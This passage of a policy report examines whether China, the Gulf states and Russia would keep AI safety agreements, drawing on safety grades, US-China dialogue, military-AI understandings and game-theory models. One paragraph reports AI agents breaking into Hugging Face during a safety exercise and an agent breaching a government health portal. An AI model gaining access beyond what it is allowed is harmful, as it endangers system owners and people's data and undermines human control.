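The Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns for limits on AI, graded eight developers on their safety practices in its *AI Safety Index* of December 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The other five, Zhipu, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, xAI and Meta, received grades in the D range. No company scored above a D for its plans to keep control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

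These grades are partly subjective and depend heavily on what companies publish. The main gap was between the three leading American laboratories and everyone else. xAI and Meta had signed the Seoul commitments and published frameworks, yet they did little better than Chinese companies that had published none. Publishing a framework is therefore weak evidence of safe practice. The Chinese companies' poor grades are also only weak evidence of the effects of authoritarian rule, since companies trying to catch up have less time and money for safety in any country.

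### China's safety network and its frameworks

Britain and the United States set up government institutes to test frontier models. China's counterpart is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which launched in February 2025 alongside the Paris summit. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes it as a network of existing bodies centred on Tsinghua University in Beijing. Its leading figures include Fu Ying, a former deputy foreign minister, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science.

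The network's main job is to represent China abroad. As of June 2025, it did not test models itself and had no power over any developer. Some of its members do test models, for example to see whether they will help someone make dangerous chemicals, but Singer and colleagues say the quality of that work is sometimes unclear. They think several of the experts are sincerely worried about a catastrophe, while the government probably supports the network mostly because it wants a place in international discussions. The experts may also gain influence in Beijing from the access the network gives them.

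Singer and colleagues proposed the July 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai as an early test of the experts' influence, to see whether concrete commitments would follow. There, Premier Li Qiang presented a 13-point Global AI Governance Action Plan, which calls for risk assessment, testing and sharing information about threats, as well as more data centres, open-source models and help for developing countries. The plan sets no deadlines or limits on any model and is addressed to the world in general, so it is hard to see how China could break it. On this test, the experts had drawn attention to their concerns but had not secured a commitment.

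The government's AI Safety Governance Framework is more technical. A standards body published the first edition in September 2024, a second a year later, and another update on 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei called for a slowdown. According to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses 'self-serving' AI slowdown call*, the new version describes a tendency in AI towards "recursive self-improvement", the danger at the centre of Amodei's essay. It also warns that the speed and direction of AI development may exceed people's ability to foresee and control it.

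This matters for A, the ruler's own loss from unsafe AI, because it shows that loss of control had appeared in an official document drafted under the guidance of China's internet regulator. But the framework is guidance and does not oblige anyone to slow down. A company that ignores it breaks the law only if a binding rule contains the same requirement. The 2023 rules on generative AI exempt models that a developer keeps to itself, so loss of control lies largely outside the rules that companies must obey.

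### From Beijing to Washington, May to September 2026

After Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026, the Chinese foreign ministry announced that they had agreed to hold a dialogue on it between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The announcement gave no date or agenda. DigiChina's forum of specialists, *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, describes the promise of the summit's new channels as uncertain. In June 2026, Bessent said that America's biggest risk on AI was China getting ahead, according to Seth's *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (2026).

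Beijing reacted with hostility to Amodei's September proposal, its first prominent chance to respond to a call for slower frontier development. The foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". A 14 September editorial in the state-owned *China Daily*, quoted in The Straits Times, called the plan self-serving. It argued that American chip restrictions had failed to stop Chinese companies from building competitive models, so the leading American developers now wanted restrictions on software too. It added that "a global AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global".

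The Chinese argument that a pause would lock in American dominance holds if the pause binds both countries equally, but not if only America slows down. Beijing has a stronger objection to the chip controls and action against distillation that Amodei wanted alongside the slowdown, because a Chinese leader who accepted them would help preserve America's lead.

How much China would lose from a shared pause depends on how far behind it is, and the Chinese case is not entirely consistent about this. Qi's article for the *Global Times* cites a Stanford index that found a performance gap of only 2.7 per cent between the best American and Chinese models. If that were the whole gap, a pause would leave the two countries almost level, and China would mainly lose the chance to overtake, which matters more if it expects to keep gaining. But models with similar test scores can differ on harder work, and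 a pause on training would leave America with far more chips to run its existing models. A country short of compute therefore has a reasonable case against a shared pause.

Washington also refused to slow down. The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said a moratorium would cost America its competitive edge over China, and Bessent said it was important to stay ahead, according to Qi. So Beijing had turned down an idea from company executives that the American government also opposed. Beijing has never had to respond to an official American offer of equal limits, and its September answer is little evidence of how it would respond to one. It did not make such an offer itself.

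### The dialogue and the incident channel

The two governments reached their AI agreement through their trade negotiators. At talks in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September, Bessent and China's vice premier He Lifeng agreed to set up the dialogue and held a first session, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Placing AI in the trade talks gives it the attention of two powerful officials, but a quarrel over tariffs or chips could then interrupt the dialogue.

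At the White House on 24 September, Xi said that both countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI "always under human control", The Business Times reported in *'Under human control'* (2026). Trump had posted beforehand that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and claimed, "That is China's position also", according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi sounded more cautious than Trump but did not propose any limit, so Trump's description of the Chinese position was close to accurate in that respect.

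After the summit, China and the United States both confirmed the dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. Yeni Safak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that Bessent suggested discussing uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups. Guo welcomed the dialogue but said the United Nations should have the central role in governing AI.

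By mid-November, neither Washington nor Beijing had said who would staff the warning channel, which incidents would count or what a government should do after a warning. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) cites Christopher LaRoche's concern that, without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need a domestic system requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. Without one, a Chinese company might not tell Beijing about an incident, and Beijing could then fail to warn Washington without breaking its promise.

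Triolo expects that one likely trigger would be an AI agent getting into websites or other internet resources without permission. According to VOA, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models had already broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, during a safety exercise, and Australia later reported that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. An American company disclosed its agents' intrusions under pressure from victims and the press. A Chinese laboratory would face less of that pressure at home, so the channel would be most useful for the incidents Beijing could most easily hide.

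Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks these limited results may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. In his view, America is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. VOA's other experts had similarly modest hopes for November, mainly that each side would explain how it saw the risks.

### The Shenzhen understanding

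On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations that he expected the two sides to use their next meeting to compare ways of testing models before release and of keeping human judgement "firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries. China's public summary of the planned dialogue did not mention testing or human judgement, as EconoTimes noted, so the agenda he described was an American expectation.

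Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi repeated that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The Chinese account does not mention military decisions. VOA reported that at the regional summit in the same city, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI but also said "we have to watch it".

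The next day, Bessent was more specific, telling CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* also quotes a narrower version from the same interview, in which no "major military operation" should start without a person involved. The first version could cover a drone choosing a target, while the second might cover little more than the decision to begin a campaign.

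VOA reports that the understanding appeared in no written statement after the talks. Neither government had explained how it would work or be monitored, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. There is a better documented precedent from November 2024, when Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House recorded this in its official account of the meeting. The Shenzhen understanding would go much further if it covered all military decisions, but so far it is known only from one American official's description.

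Under the narrow reading, the promise probably requires China to give up nothing, since Xi has no wish to let software start a war for him. The broad reading could require a military sacrifice. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before an opponent does. Requiring a person to approve every step would slow it down. But even the broad reading would restrict only the use of AI in war, so both countries could keep training more capable models.

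By late November there was no sign of anything stronger. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* describes a warm summit without a major breakthrough, held days after Washington again tightened its chip restrictions. According to the same newspaper's *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*, Beijing said these restrictions violated the two leaders' understandings but kept its side of the trade truce, and on 24 November it extended a pause on its own export curbs. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Florida.

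### What the Gulf states promised in return for chips

The UAE and Saudi Arabia have made broad promises about frontier AI. Both signed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries and the European Union agreed to cooperate on the risks of frontier AI. At Seoul in 2024, both joined a ministerial statement in favour of shared thresholds for severe risks. China did not sign that statement. Neither document is legally binding.

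The Gulf states' more specific commitments concern the security of American chips. When Trump visited Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the United States and the UAE announced a plan for a vast AI campus there. According to the White House fact sheet, the UAE agreed to bring its national security regulations closer to America's, with strong protections against the diversion of American technology. It also agreed to pay for data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as its own.

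In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-owned AI company, each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips. The department made the approvals conditional on strict security and reporting requirements. Washington can enforce these promises by refusing the next shipment if a company breaks them.

G42, the UAE's leading AI company, had already given up valuable Chinese business ties to meet US security demands and gain this access. In late 2023 its chief executive said the company was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both China and the United States, and its investment fund then sold its holdings in Chinese companies. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 and announced that a binding agreement, with assurances to the US and UAE governments, supported the deal.

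But it gave up that business to get more compute. These safeguards determine who can use the chips and whether anyone can move them to China, but they don't limit how capable a model the Gulf companies may train. Keeping the promise brings the rulers of Abu Dhabi and Riyadh growth and standing, which they would lose by breaking it. A cap on compute would reverse that incentive, because it would limit what they had made concessions to obtain. Their record on chips is therefore a poor guide to whether they would accept a cap.

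### Russia's position

In October 2021, Sberbank, Yandex and others in Russia signed a voluntary Code of Ethics for AI with a clause warning about recursive self-improvement, five years before the Chinese standards body published a similar warning. The clause recommends that developers cooperate to identify attempts to build "strong", or general, AI and to prevent any threats from it, and says the state should control the use of such systems. No Russian company was close to building one, so the clause didn't require them to give anything up.

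Russia's own documents put AI development first. Its national AI strategy, which President Vladimir Putin approved in 2019 and revised in February 2024, sets goals for computing power, research and the use of AI across the economy. Putin told an AI conference in Moscow in November 2023 that banning the technology was impossible. At the same conference two years later, he said Russia must not depend on foreign models in critical areas, which he presented as a matter of sovereignty.

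Russia has opposed even a modest step towards international rules on military AI. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further talks on autonomous weapons, with only Russia, Belarus and North Korea against. Putin met Trump and Xi together in Shenzhen, but Bessent attributed the understanding on military decisions only to Trump and Xi. Keeping humans in charge of weapons would be a bigger sacrifice for Russia than limiting its few frontier models, because both armies in its war in Ukraine increasingly rely on drones.

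### The promises in order of cost

The table lists these promises in the same order as before: notification, testing, licensing, compute caps and pauses. "Sacrifice" means giving up growth, power or business that the state or company would otherwise have kept.

| Promise | Place in the order | Who can enforce it | Known sacrifice so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China incident channel | Notification | Nobody | None |
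| US–China exchange of testing methods | Below a duty to test | Nobody | None |
| Chinese companies' pledge, 2024 | Testing and disclosure | Nobody directly, though the ministry has influence | None |
| China's AI Safety Governance Framework | Mostly testing and oversight | Regulators, if they turn it into rules | None |
| Seoul commitments | Testing, with a pause as a last resort | Nobody in China or the Gulf | None by a Chinese or Gulf signatory |
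| Gulf chip security | Similar to licensing, but controls access to chips | The US government | G42's Chinese investments and suppliers |
| Shenzhen understanding | Outside the order, since it limits military use | Nobody | None |
| Russian ethics code | Below notification | Nobody | None |

No authoritarian state has accepted a cap on compute or a pause in its own AI development, the two commitments that would sacrifice the most growth or power. The American government has not accepted either one. Among the less demanding promises, only those made by the Gulf states have required a substantial sacrifice, which the United States demanded and provided chips in return for.

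The incident channel may be the first Chinese promise to be seriously tested. If an agent built by a Chinese company broke into an American hospital's network, Beijing would have to choose between warning Washington quickly and waiting to see whether anyone traced the attack. A prompt warning would be embarrassing and might bring new sanctions on the company. This would be a small sacrifice compared with giving up a frontier model, but China has not yet had to make even a sacrifice of this size in public.

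## Why an authoritarian promise is hard to believe in an AI race

If China promised to hold back its frontier models in return for an American promise, each government would have to decide whether to believe the other. Both could be sincere when they signed and still break the agreement later, because AI could change which of them was stronger. Two democracies would face this problem too. Autocracy can make it worse, but how much worse depends on the kind of autocracy.

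### When a sincere promise stops binding

War wastes lives and money, so two rival states should usually be able to reach a deal that both prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why they sometimes fail. One of his answers is the commitment problem. Both sides would gain from a deal, but one expects the other to have reason to break it later, and no world government can enforce it. This can happen even if neither side is greedy, and in Fearon's model it prevents a deal between states that understand each other perfectly.

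Fearon illustrates this with the First World War. In 1914 German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have liked to promise not to exploit its future strength in the Balkans, but Fearon argues that such a promise was so obviously unenforceable that it wasn't worth proposing. He claims that this fear made German leaders more willing to risk war, but not that it caused the war by itself.

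*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) works out how large a shift in power has to be before a deal fails. Suppose two states share something worth 1 unit a year. A war would permanently destroy a fifth of it and give the rest to the winner. The rising state has a 40 per cent chance of winning now and a 70 per cent chance from next year on. If the declining state fights today, it can expect 60 per cent of 0.8, or 0.48 a year. If it waits, the rising state can demand what it would expect from fighting, 70 per cent of 0.8, which leaves the declining state 0.44. A patient declining state therefore fights, even if the rising state offers it everything this year. If the rising state's chance grew only to 60 per cent, waiting would leave the declining state 0.52, so it would not fight.

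For very patient states, Powell's general rule is that a deal fails when

Δ(1 − d) > d,

where Δ is the shift in the chance of winning and d is the share that war destroys. When d is a fifth, any shift above 25 percentage points is too large.

Powell finds the same pattern in coups and civil wars, where someone accepts losses to lock in a share while he still can. Leaving an AI agreement is not war, but a sprint to build a stronger model would be a similar step. If China were six months behind and signed a limit that bound both countries, it would like the limit partly because it held America back. If China then drew level, that reason would disappear, and Beijing might find that it would gain by leaving, even though nobody there had ever meant to cheat.

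The American promise has a similar weakness. If the United States came to possess far stronger AI, only goodwill would hold it to its earlier promise to leave the Chinese Communist Party in power. Patell and Guest (2026) call this the "power shift" problem in *Demonstrating Restraint*, their paper on how America could reassure its rivals. They also describe a "type shift" problem, where the people in charge may change, or may start to want different things once overwhelming power is within reach.

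### Why fast-moving AI is a hard case

Fearon compares some rivals to two gunslingers. Each would rather live in peace than fight a duel, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. People who deal with each other repeatedly usually keep their promises because a cheat loses future business, but a gunslinger who has been shot in the back can't retaliate. If frontier AI could give one country lasting dominance, the threat to stop cooperating afterwards would be nearly worthless. The victim would have to respond before the advantage became decisive, and Gan (2026) argues in *Agreements Have a Clock* that the time to do so shrinks during a pause.

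Another difficulty is that the two sides would be bargaining over a source of power. In 1939 Finland refused to give Stalin a few small islands that he seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad. Fearon says a main reason was that the Finns expected him to use the islands to press for more. Compute is similar, because a country that gives up chips, or lets its lead shrink, negotiates from a weaker position next time.

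Such concessions need not lead to war, however. Powell describes later work by Fearon in which two states bargaining over territory keep adjusting the terms and never fight, provided that each small concession changes the balance of power only slightly. The bargaining can break down if one concession shifts the balance suddenly, as the loss of a mountain pass might.

How believable an authoritarian promise is depends heavily on how AI turns into power. If each new model makes its owner a little stronger, China and the United States could revise their limits as they went. If AI that builds its own successors could let one country overtake the other within months, they probably could not. Anyone who expects such a rapid shift has reason to distrust a democracy's promise as well. Patell and Guest are somewhat more hopeful. They point out that a rival may doubt that AI can bring a decisive advantage,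 or may expect the advantage to be temporary, and would then need less reassurance.

### Two models of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) offers a model of what the two sides would do without an agreement, in which teams trade safety for speed. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between zero and a maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works. If the AI doesn't work, there is a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone. A working AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 minus "enmity" to the loser, so at an enmity of 1, losing is as bad as a disaster.

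Suppose two teams know that their capabilities are 1.2 and 0.9, and enmity is 1. If the leader chose full safety, it would score 0.2, and its rival could win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.7. The leader therefore cuts its safety too. It has to keep cutting until its safety reaches 0.3, where the rival could not overtake it even with no precautions. The chance of disaster is then 70 per cent. If the capabilities were 1.4 and 0.5, the leader could stop at 0.9, and the chance of disaster would be 10 per cent.

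The table uses the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to give the average chance of disaster for two teams whose capabilities can be anything from 0 to 1.5.

| What each team knows | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 25% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 50% | 33% |
| Both capabilities | 52% | 30% |

The risk is lowest when teams don't know where they stand, because they can't tell when cutting safety would win the race. But no government could restore that ignorance, since laboratories know roughly how good their own models are. Lower enmity reduces the risk in every row. More competitors usually increase it. With five teams instead of two, the figure in the first row rises from 25 to 70 per cent.

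Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to this model. They call how reliably the better performer wins "decisiveness". In their formula, a state with a performance lead of 0.2 has a 55 per cent chance of winning when decisiveness is 1 and an 88 per cent chance when it is 10. The earlier model is the extreme case in which the better performer always wins.

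In these results, more decisive races are usually more dangerous. States that discover they are far apart in capability compete less, but states that discover they are close cut safety drastically. The first effect is larger in most races, so they are safer when capabilities are public than when each state knows only its own. The second effect is larger in very decisive races. Danger also rises if the loser's carelessness can cause a disaster too, because each side then leaves some of the safety work to the other.

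An inspector who confirms that China has kept its promise may also reveal that China is closer than Washington thought, which could start the sprint that the inspection was supposed to prevent. Secrecy can also start a sprint, as Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate with Albert Einstein's remark that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one. They expect races to be decisive when a new technology extends an existing one. Frontier AI seems to fit that description in part, since more compute has reliably produced better models, but nobody knows exactly what it would take to build a system that would let one state dominate a rival.

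In both models, states cut safety even though they would lose everything in a disaster. A ruler who fears unsafe AI may still race unless he expects his rival to hold back, as in the earlier prisoner's dilemma with the danger of racing added. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) reaches a similar result for companies. When the danger is high relative to profits, each company prefers to stop if and only if its rivals stop. If companies can't properly observe whether the others have stopped, the race becomes a war of attrition.

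*Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that a country that is behind will not use a risky technology until it catches up, as long as the rivalry is only moderate or the country isn't very capable. If this applies to China, its safety promises become harder to believe as the gap closes.

### Who can punish an autocrat for breaking his word?

A U.S. president who secretly broke an AI agreement would risk leaks, lawsuits and congressional hearings. A Chinese leader has much less to fear from these, because the party controls the courts and the press, and the legislature almost never refuses it anything. Political scientists call the political damage a leader suffers at home for backing down from a public stand "audience costs." *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War* finds that a free press and the rules for appointing or removing the executive play an important part in determining these costs. Scholars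 long assumed that democracies were therefore more credible.

The political scientist Jessica Weeks challenged this assumption in 2008. She argued that even without voters, an autocrat must answer to senior officials and officers if they can remove him. This makes his word credible only if they can plot without his finding out, they dislike seeing him back down, and foreigners can see that he is vulnerable. The Soviet elite removed Nikita Khrushchev in 1964 after plotters won over the secret police, and nearly all top officials kept their jobs. Stalin and Saddam Hussein, by contrast, controlled both the secret police and appointments, so almost nobody around them could organise against them.

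Weeks separated autocracies by type in data on military disputes and found that democracies were no better at showing resolve than most types. The exceptions were personal dictatorships, some monarchies and unstable regimes. By this reasoning, a party with a collective leadership can make a more believable promise than a strongman. Vladimir Putin's Russia looks like a personal dictatorship, and Saudi Arabia has moved in that direction since Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman detained dozens of princes and businessmen in 2017.

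The argument applies less well to a promise of restraint. Weeks tested it on military threats, and officials who punish a leader for abandoning a threat want their country to look strong. They might not object if he broke an AI limit and made China stronger, and might even blame him for keeping it, particularly if the public saw the limit as a concession to America. Some of these officials would also be taking part in a secret breach. The officials would have a clearer reason to punish him if he were caught and the resulting sanctions hurt them. Patell and Guest have a similar doubt about the United States, where voters may not want to punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if America seemed to benefit.

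### China under Xi

In March 2018 China's legislature voted 2,958 to two to abolish the two-term limit on the presidency. The office has little power of its own, and Xi Jinping's more important posts, as head of the party and the armed forces, never had formal term limits. But the vote showed that he did not intend to retire after ten years, as his predecessor Hu Jintao had, and in October 2022 he began a third term as party leader.

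He has since removed many of the people who might have restrained him. After October 2022, six officers sat with him on the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. By the end of January 2026, the authorities had expelled or begun investigating five of them, including Zhang Youxia, the senior vice-chairman.

These purges may show that Xi is strong enough to dismiss anyone, or that he had found disloyalty and was afraid of it. Outsiders cannot tell which, and this is itself a problem because Weeks argues that foreigners must be able to see whether the elite could punish him. The party still has a Politburo and regular procedures, and a catastrophe might unite its senior members against him. But Xi controls security and appointments, which makes China closer to a personal regime than it was under Hu, so a Chinese promise now depends more on what he thinks is good for him.

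In the short run, this could make the promise more stable. If Xi decided that a frontier limit protected his rule, few people could force him to abandon it. But he is 73 and has not named a successor. Whoever follows him would inherit a limit they hadn't chosen and, as a new leader, would have reasons to show they were in charge.

### Does a secure ruler keep longer promises?

A ruler who expects to stay in power has more to gain from an agreement that pays off slowly. If his risk of losing power is 0.5 per cent a year, he can expect to be in office for about 19 years of a 20-year agreement. At 10 per cent a year, he can expect about eight. If rulers care only about their time in office, the insecure one will therefore give up much less today for safety in the 2040s. Xi may be politically secure, but at his age he cannot count on anything close to 19 more years in power.

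However, a long horizon can make a ruler less willing to keep a bargain. In Powell's example, the declining state could have everything this year and a 0.44 share each year afterwards. The ruler with a 10 per cent yearly risk would accept, because he might not still be ruling when the share falls, but the secure ruler would fight. Security therefore helps an AI agreement only if the ruler expects the agreement to keep the balance of power roughly steady. If he thinks it will leave China steadily weaker, his long horizon gives him a reason to break it early.

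Powell also models a ruling faction that chooses a war its country would be better off avoiding, because victory would improve the faction's chance of staying in power. The temptation is greater when control of the state is more valuable. Control is often more valuable in autocracies, where a deposed ruler may go to prison instead of retiring with a pension, as a defeated American president usually does.

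### American exits and Chinese doubts

Democracies have a weakness of their own because elections regularly replace the people who made the promise. The United States signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences, with the Soviet Union in 1972. President George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal in December 2001, and America left six months later. In 2015 the United States agreed to lift sanctions on Iran in return for limits on its nuclear programme. President Trump abandoned that deal in May 2018, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. America left the Paris Agreement on climate change in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026.

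American AI policy has been no steadier. President Biden issued an executive order in 2023 that required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government, and Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. A new president will take over in January 2029, so even an agreement that Trump kept might last little more than two years.

All of these withdrawals were open. Bush used a withdrawal clause in the ABM Treaty, and the Iran deal was a political understanding that the Senate had never approved as a treaty. Judging by how their institutions work, America is more likely than China to leave an AI agreement openly, which at least warns its partner, and China is better able to break one in secret. Six months' notice was adequate for missile defences, which take years to build, but six months is about the whole gap between the two countries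 in AI.

If Beijing doubts that America will stay in the agreement, it has less reason to keep its own promise. The ruler in this report's first example cheated if the chance of timely detection was below 32 per cent. Suppose that 10 of the 15 points he would lose if caught are the value of the agreement itself. If he thinks there is an even chance that America will soon leave anyway, his expected loss of those 10 points falls to 5, and the threshold rises to 40 per cent. Keeping the promise also becomes riskier, because America might leave with a head start. If that risk increases his gain from cheating from 10 points to 13, the threshold rises to about 48 per cent.

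He might then start a small secret project as insurance, with no plan to overtake anyone unless America left first. American intelligence could not reliably distinguish this project from an attempt to win the race. If it found the project, Washington would probably treat it as proof that China had never meant to keep its word, and might leave the agreement.

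## How authoritarian states have kept earlier international agreements

Governments appear to keep most of the treaties they sign, though there are theoretical reasons to doubt an authoritarian promise on AI. In the early 1990s the legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes concluded that states rarely set out to cheat, and that most breaches come from vague wording, weak administration or unforeseen events. If they are right, people who expect China to break an AI agreement are probably too pessimistic. But keeping treaties that require little is weak evidence that a state would keep a demanding one, and some autocracies have secretly broken arms control promises for years.

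### Why high compliance rates mislead

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, argue that states may comply with treaties because they choose ones that are easy to keep. They give the example of a school district that cuts its orchestras' rehearsals by three-quarters. A school board member finds that the orchestras make no more mistakes than those in a neighboring district and concludes that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestras may have switched to easier music. States likewise seldom spend years negotiating a treaty they expect to break.

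The useful measure is therefore a treaty's depth, or how much it changes what a state would have done anyway. The 1972 interim agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) froze the number of intercontinental missile launchers when America was building none, and it let the Soviet Union finish those under construction. Its successor, SALT II, left room for total nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent. Both governments could keep these agreements while largely following their existing plans.

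Deeper promises need stronger enforcement. Downs and colleagues illustrate this with two countries that start with tariffs of 100 per cent and agree to cut them. Each threatens to go back to high tariffs if the other cheats. For a 5 per cent cut, the threat of two periods of high tariffs is enough to prevent cheating. As the cut gets deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the deal, so the punishment has to last longer. Even the threat of a permanent return to high tariffs can't sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

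These figures depend on the model's assumptions, but the same pattern could apply to AI. The threat to end cooperation might be enough to keep a state using an incident channel but too weak to keep it within a cap on compute.

They also doubt that breaches are mostly misunderstandings. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 was unusually ambitious, and its members often broke it. Japan and Italy each built a cruiser about 20 per cent heavier than they announced, and two American aircraft carriers weighed about 36,000 tons, above the limit of 33,000. The United States missed most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics kept it from responding properly to those it knew of or suspected.

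### Whether signing changes anything

A treaty might still make a government behave better than it otherwise would. The best-known argument about this concerns Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding treaty, whose signatories promise not to restrict payments for imports and other current transactions. The political scientist Beth Simmons studied up to 133 countries between 1967 and 1997. Signatories restricted payments in about 26 per cent of the yearly observations, compared with 76 per cent for non-signatories. After allowing for economic conditions and other differences, she concluded in 2000 that signing made restrictions up to 27 percentage points less likely.

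Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, compares judging a treaty by the countries that chose to sign it to testing a medicine by letting patients decide whether to take it. If healthy people are more likely to take it, the medicine will look more effective than it is. Among countries that later signed, the share with restrictions had already fallen from 70 to 31 per cent about four years before they signed, and the International Monetary Fund usually urged countries to sign only once they had removed most of their restrictions. Von Stein used a statistical model to allow for motives that nobody can measure directly, such as a government's commitment to open markets. Signing still made a country 13 percentage points less likely to bring back restrictions in the first year after lifting them. After that, the effect almost disappeared.

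Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, reply that a treaty can attract governments already inclined to comply and also make them more likely to comply. A government that plans to sign may change its policy early, so the treaty may have caused some of the improvement seen before signing. They attribute most of the gap between the two estimates to technical choices, such as how each model handled time. They also matched between 42 and 47 signings with similar countries that hadn't signed. In the year after signing, signatories were 24 percentage points less likely to have restrictions, with an uncertainty range of about 4 to 43 points.

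The dispute is unsettled because the margin of error is wide and matching cannot control for motives that the data don't capture. Both sides find some effect, but currency rules are an easy case because no country can use a payments restriction to overpower its rivals.

Von Stein also points out that a treaty can screen governments, because those that don't mean to comply will stay out if joining is demanding. The Chinese government would reveal more about its intentions by letting monitors into its data centres before an AI agreement took effect than by only signing it.

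### Which autocracies keep their word?

States honour their military alliances in about three-quarters of the wars where these apply, according to a 2000 study by Brett Ashley Leeds and two colleagues. In a 2003 study of alliances from 1816 to 1944, Leeds found that autocracies were more likely than democracies to abandon their allies in war. Countries whose relative power or political institutions had changed since they signed were also more likely to abandon their allies, as the commitment problem would predict.

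In 2009 Leeds, Michaela Mattes and Jeremy Vogel found that autocracies, unlike democracies, often ended alliances early when a new leader came in with different supporters. This is a reason to worry about whether Xi Jinping's successor would keep China's commitments, though a successor from the same party might well depend on many of the same supporters.

Autocracies also differ from each other. Mattes and Rodríguez (2014) used computer-coded news reports of dealings between governments from 1990 to 2004 and found that single-party states cooperated more than personal or military dictatorships. They attribute this to party leaders answering to more people, being less able to change policy, and being somewhat easier for outsiders to read. But a state that cooperates often may still break a difficult promise. Chyzh (2014) looked at treaties directly in *Can You Trust a Dictator*. She suggests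 that earlier researchers may have found democracies more credible because they grouped all autocracies together, and that some autocracies may also have constraints that produce compliance.

The evidence closest to arms control is Tokhi's *When Do Dictators Comply with International Security Treaties?* (2014), which covers nuclear, chemical and biological weapons treaties in the Middle East. For the chemical and biological treaties, autocracies had an estimated 70 per cent chance of complying where institutions had limited the ruler for at least 35 years, and 46 per cent where the ruler faced few limits. The gap was larger for the nuclear treaty. Compliance was also higher where groups that depend on foreign trade had political influence.

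Iran's compliance with its nuclear commitments changed as different factions gained power. It obstructed inspectors in 2002, then mostly complied from late 2003 to 2005, when factions that wanted trade and feared sanctions controlled nuclear policy. Compliance worsened after hardliners took over and improved again with the interim deal of 2013. The percentages are rough because they cover a single region with few governments. China's old ruling party and huge export trade should make compliance more likely, but Xi has removed many of the people who could limit him.

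A ruler's own wishes may matter more when few people can stop him. Hawks are commonly thought to make peace more easily than doves because voters trust them not to give too much away. In *To Agree or Not to Agree*, a recent article on international rivals, Goldfien argues that this advantage shrinks in autocracies, where the leader needs less public approval. Doves should therefore make better peacemakers there because they want peace more. By this reasoning, Xi's beliefs about AI matter more than whether he looks tough.

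### Why dictators sign the torture convention

A dictator may also sign a treaty that he intends to break. In *Why Do Authoritarian Regimes Sign the Convention Against Torture?*, Hollyer and Rosendorff (2011) studied 129 authoritarian regimes between 1985 and 1996, 74 of which never joined the convention. Those that went on to sign scored about a third of a standard deviation higher on measures of torture than those that never signed.

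Authoritarian regimes that torture may sign the Convention against Torture because it exposes their officials to prosecution abroad if they lose power. A regime that signs and tortures anyway shows its opponents that it does not intend to give up power, and some of them stop opposing it. Consistent with this, regimes that signed survived longer than similar ones that did not. There was weaker evidence that opposition activity also fell, and that torture then declined because the regimes had less opposition to suppress.

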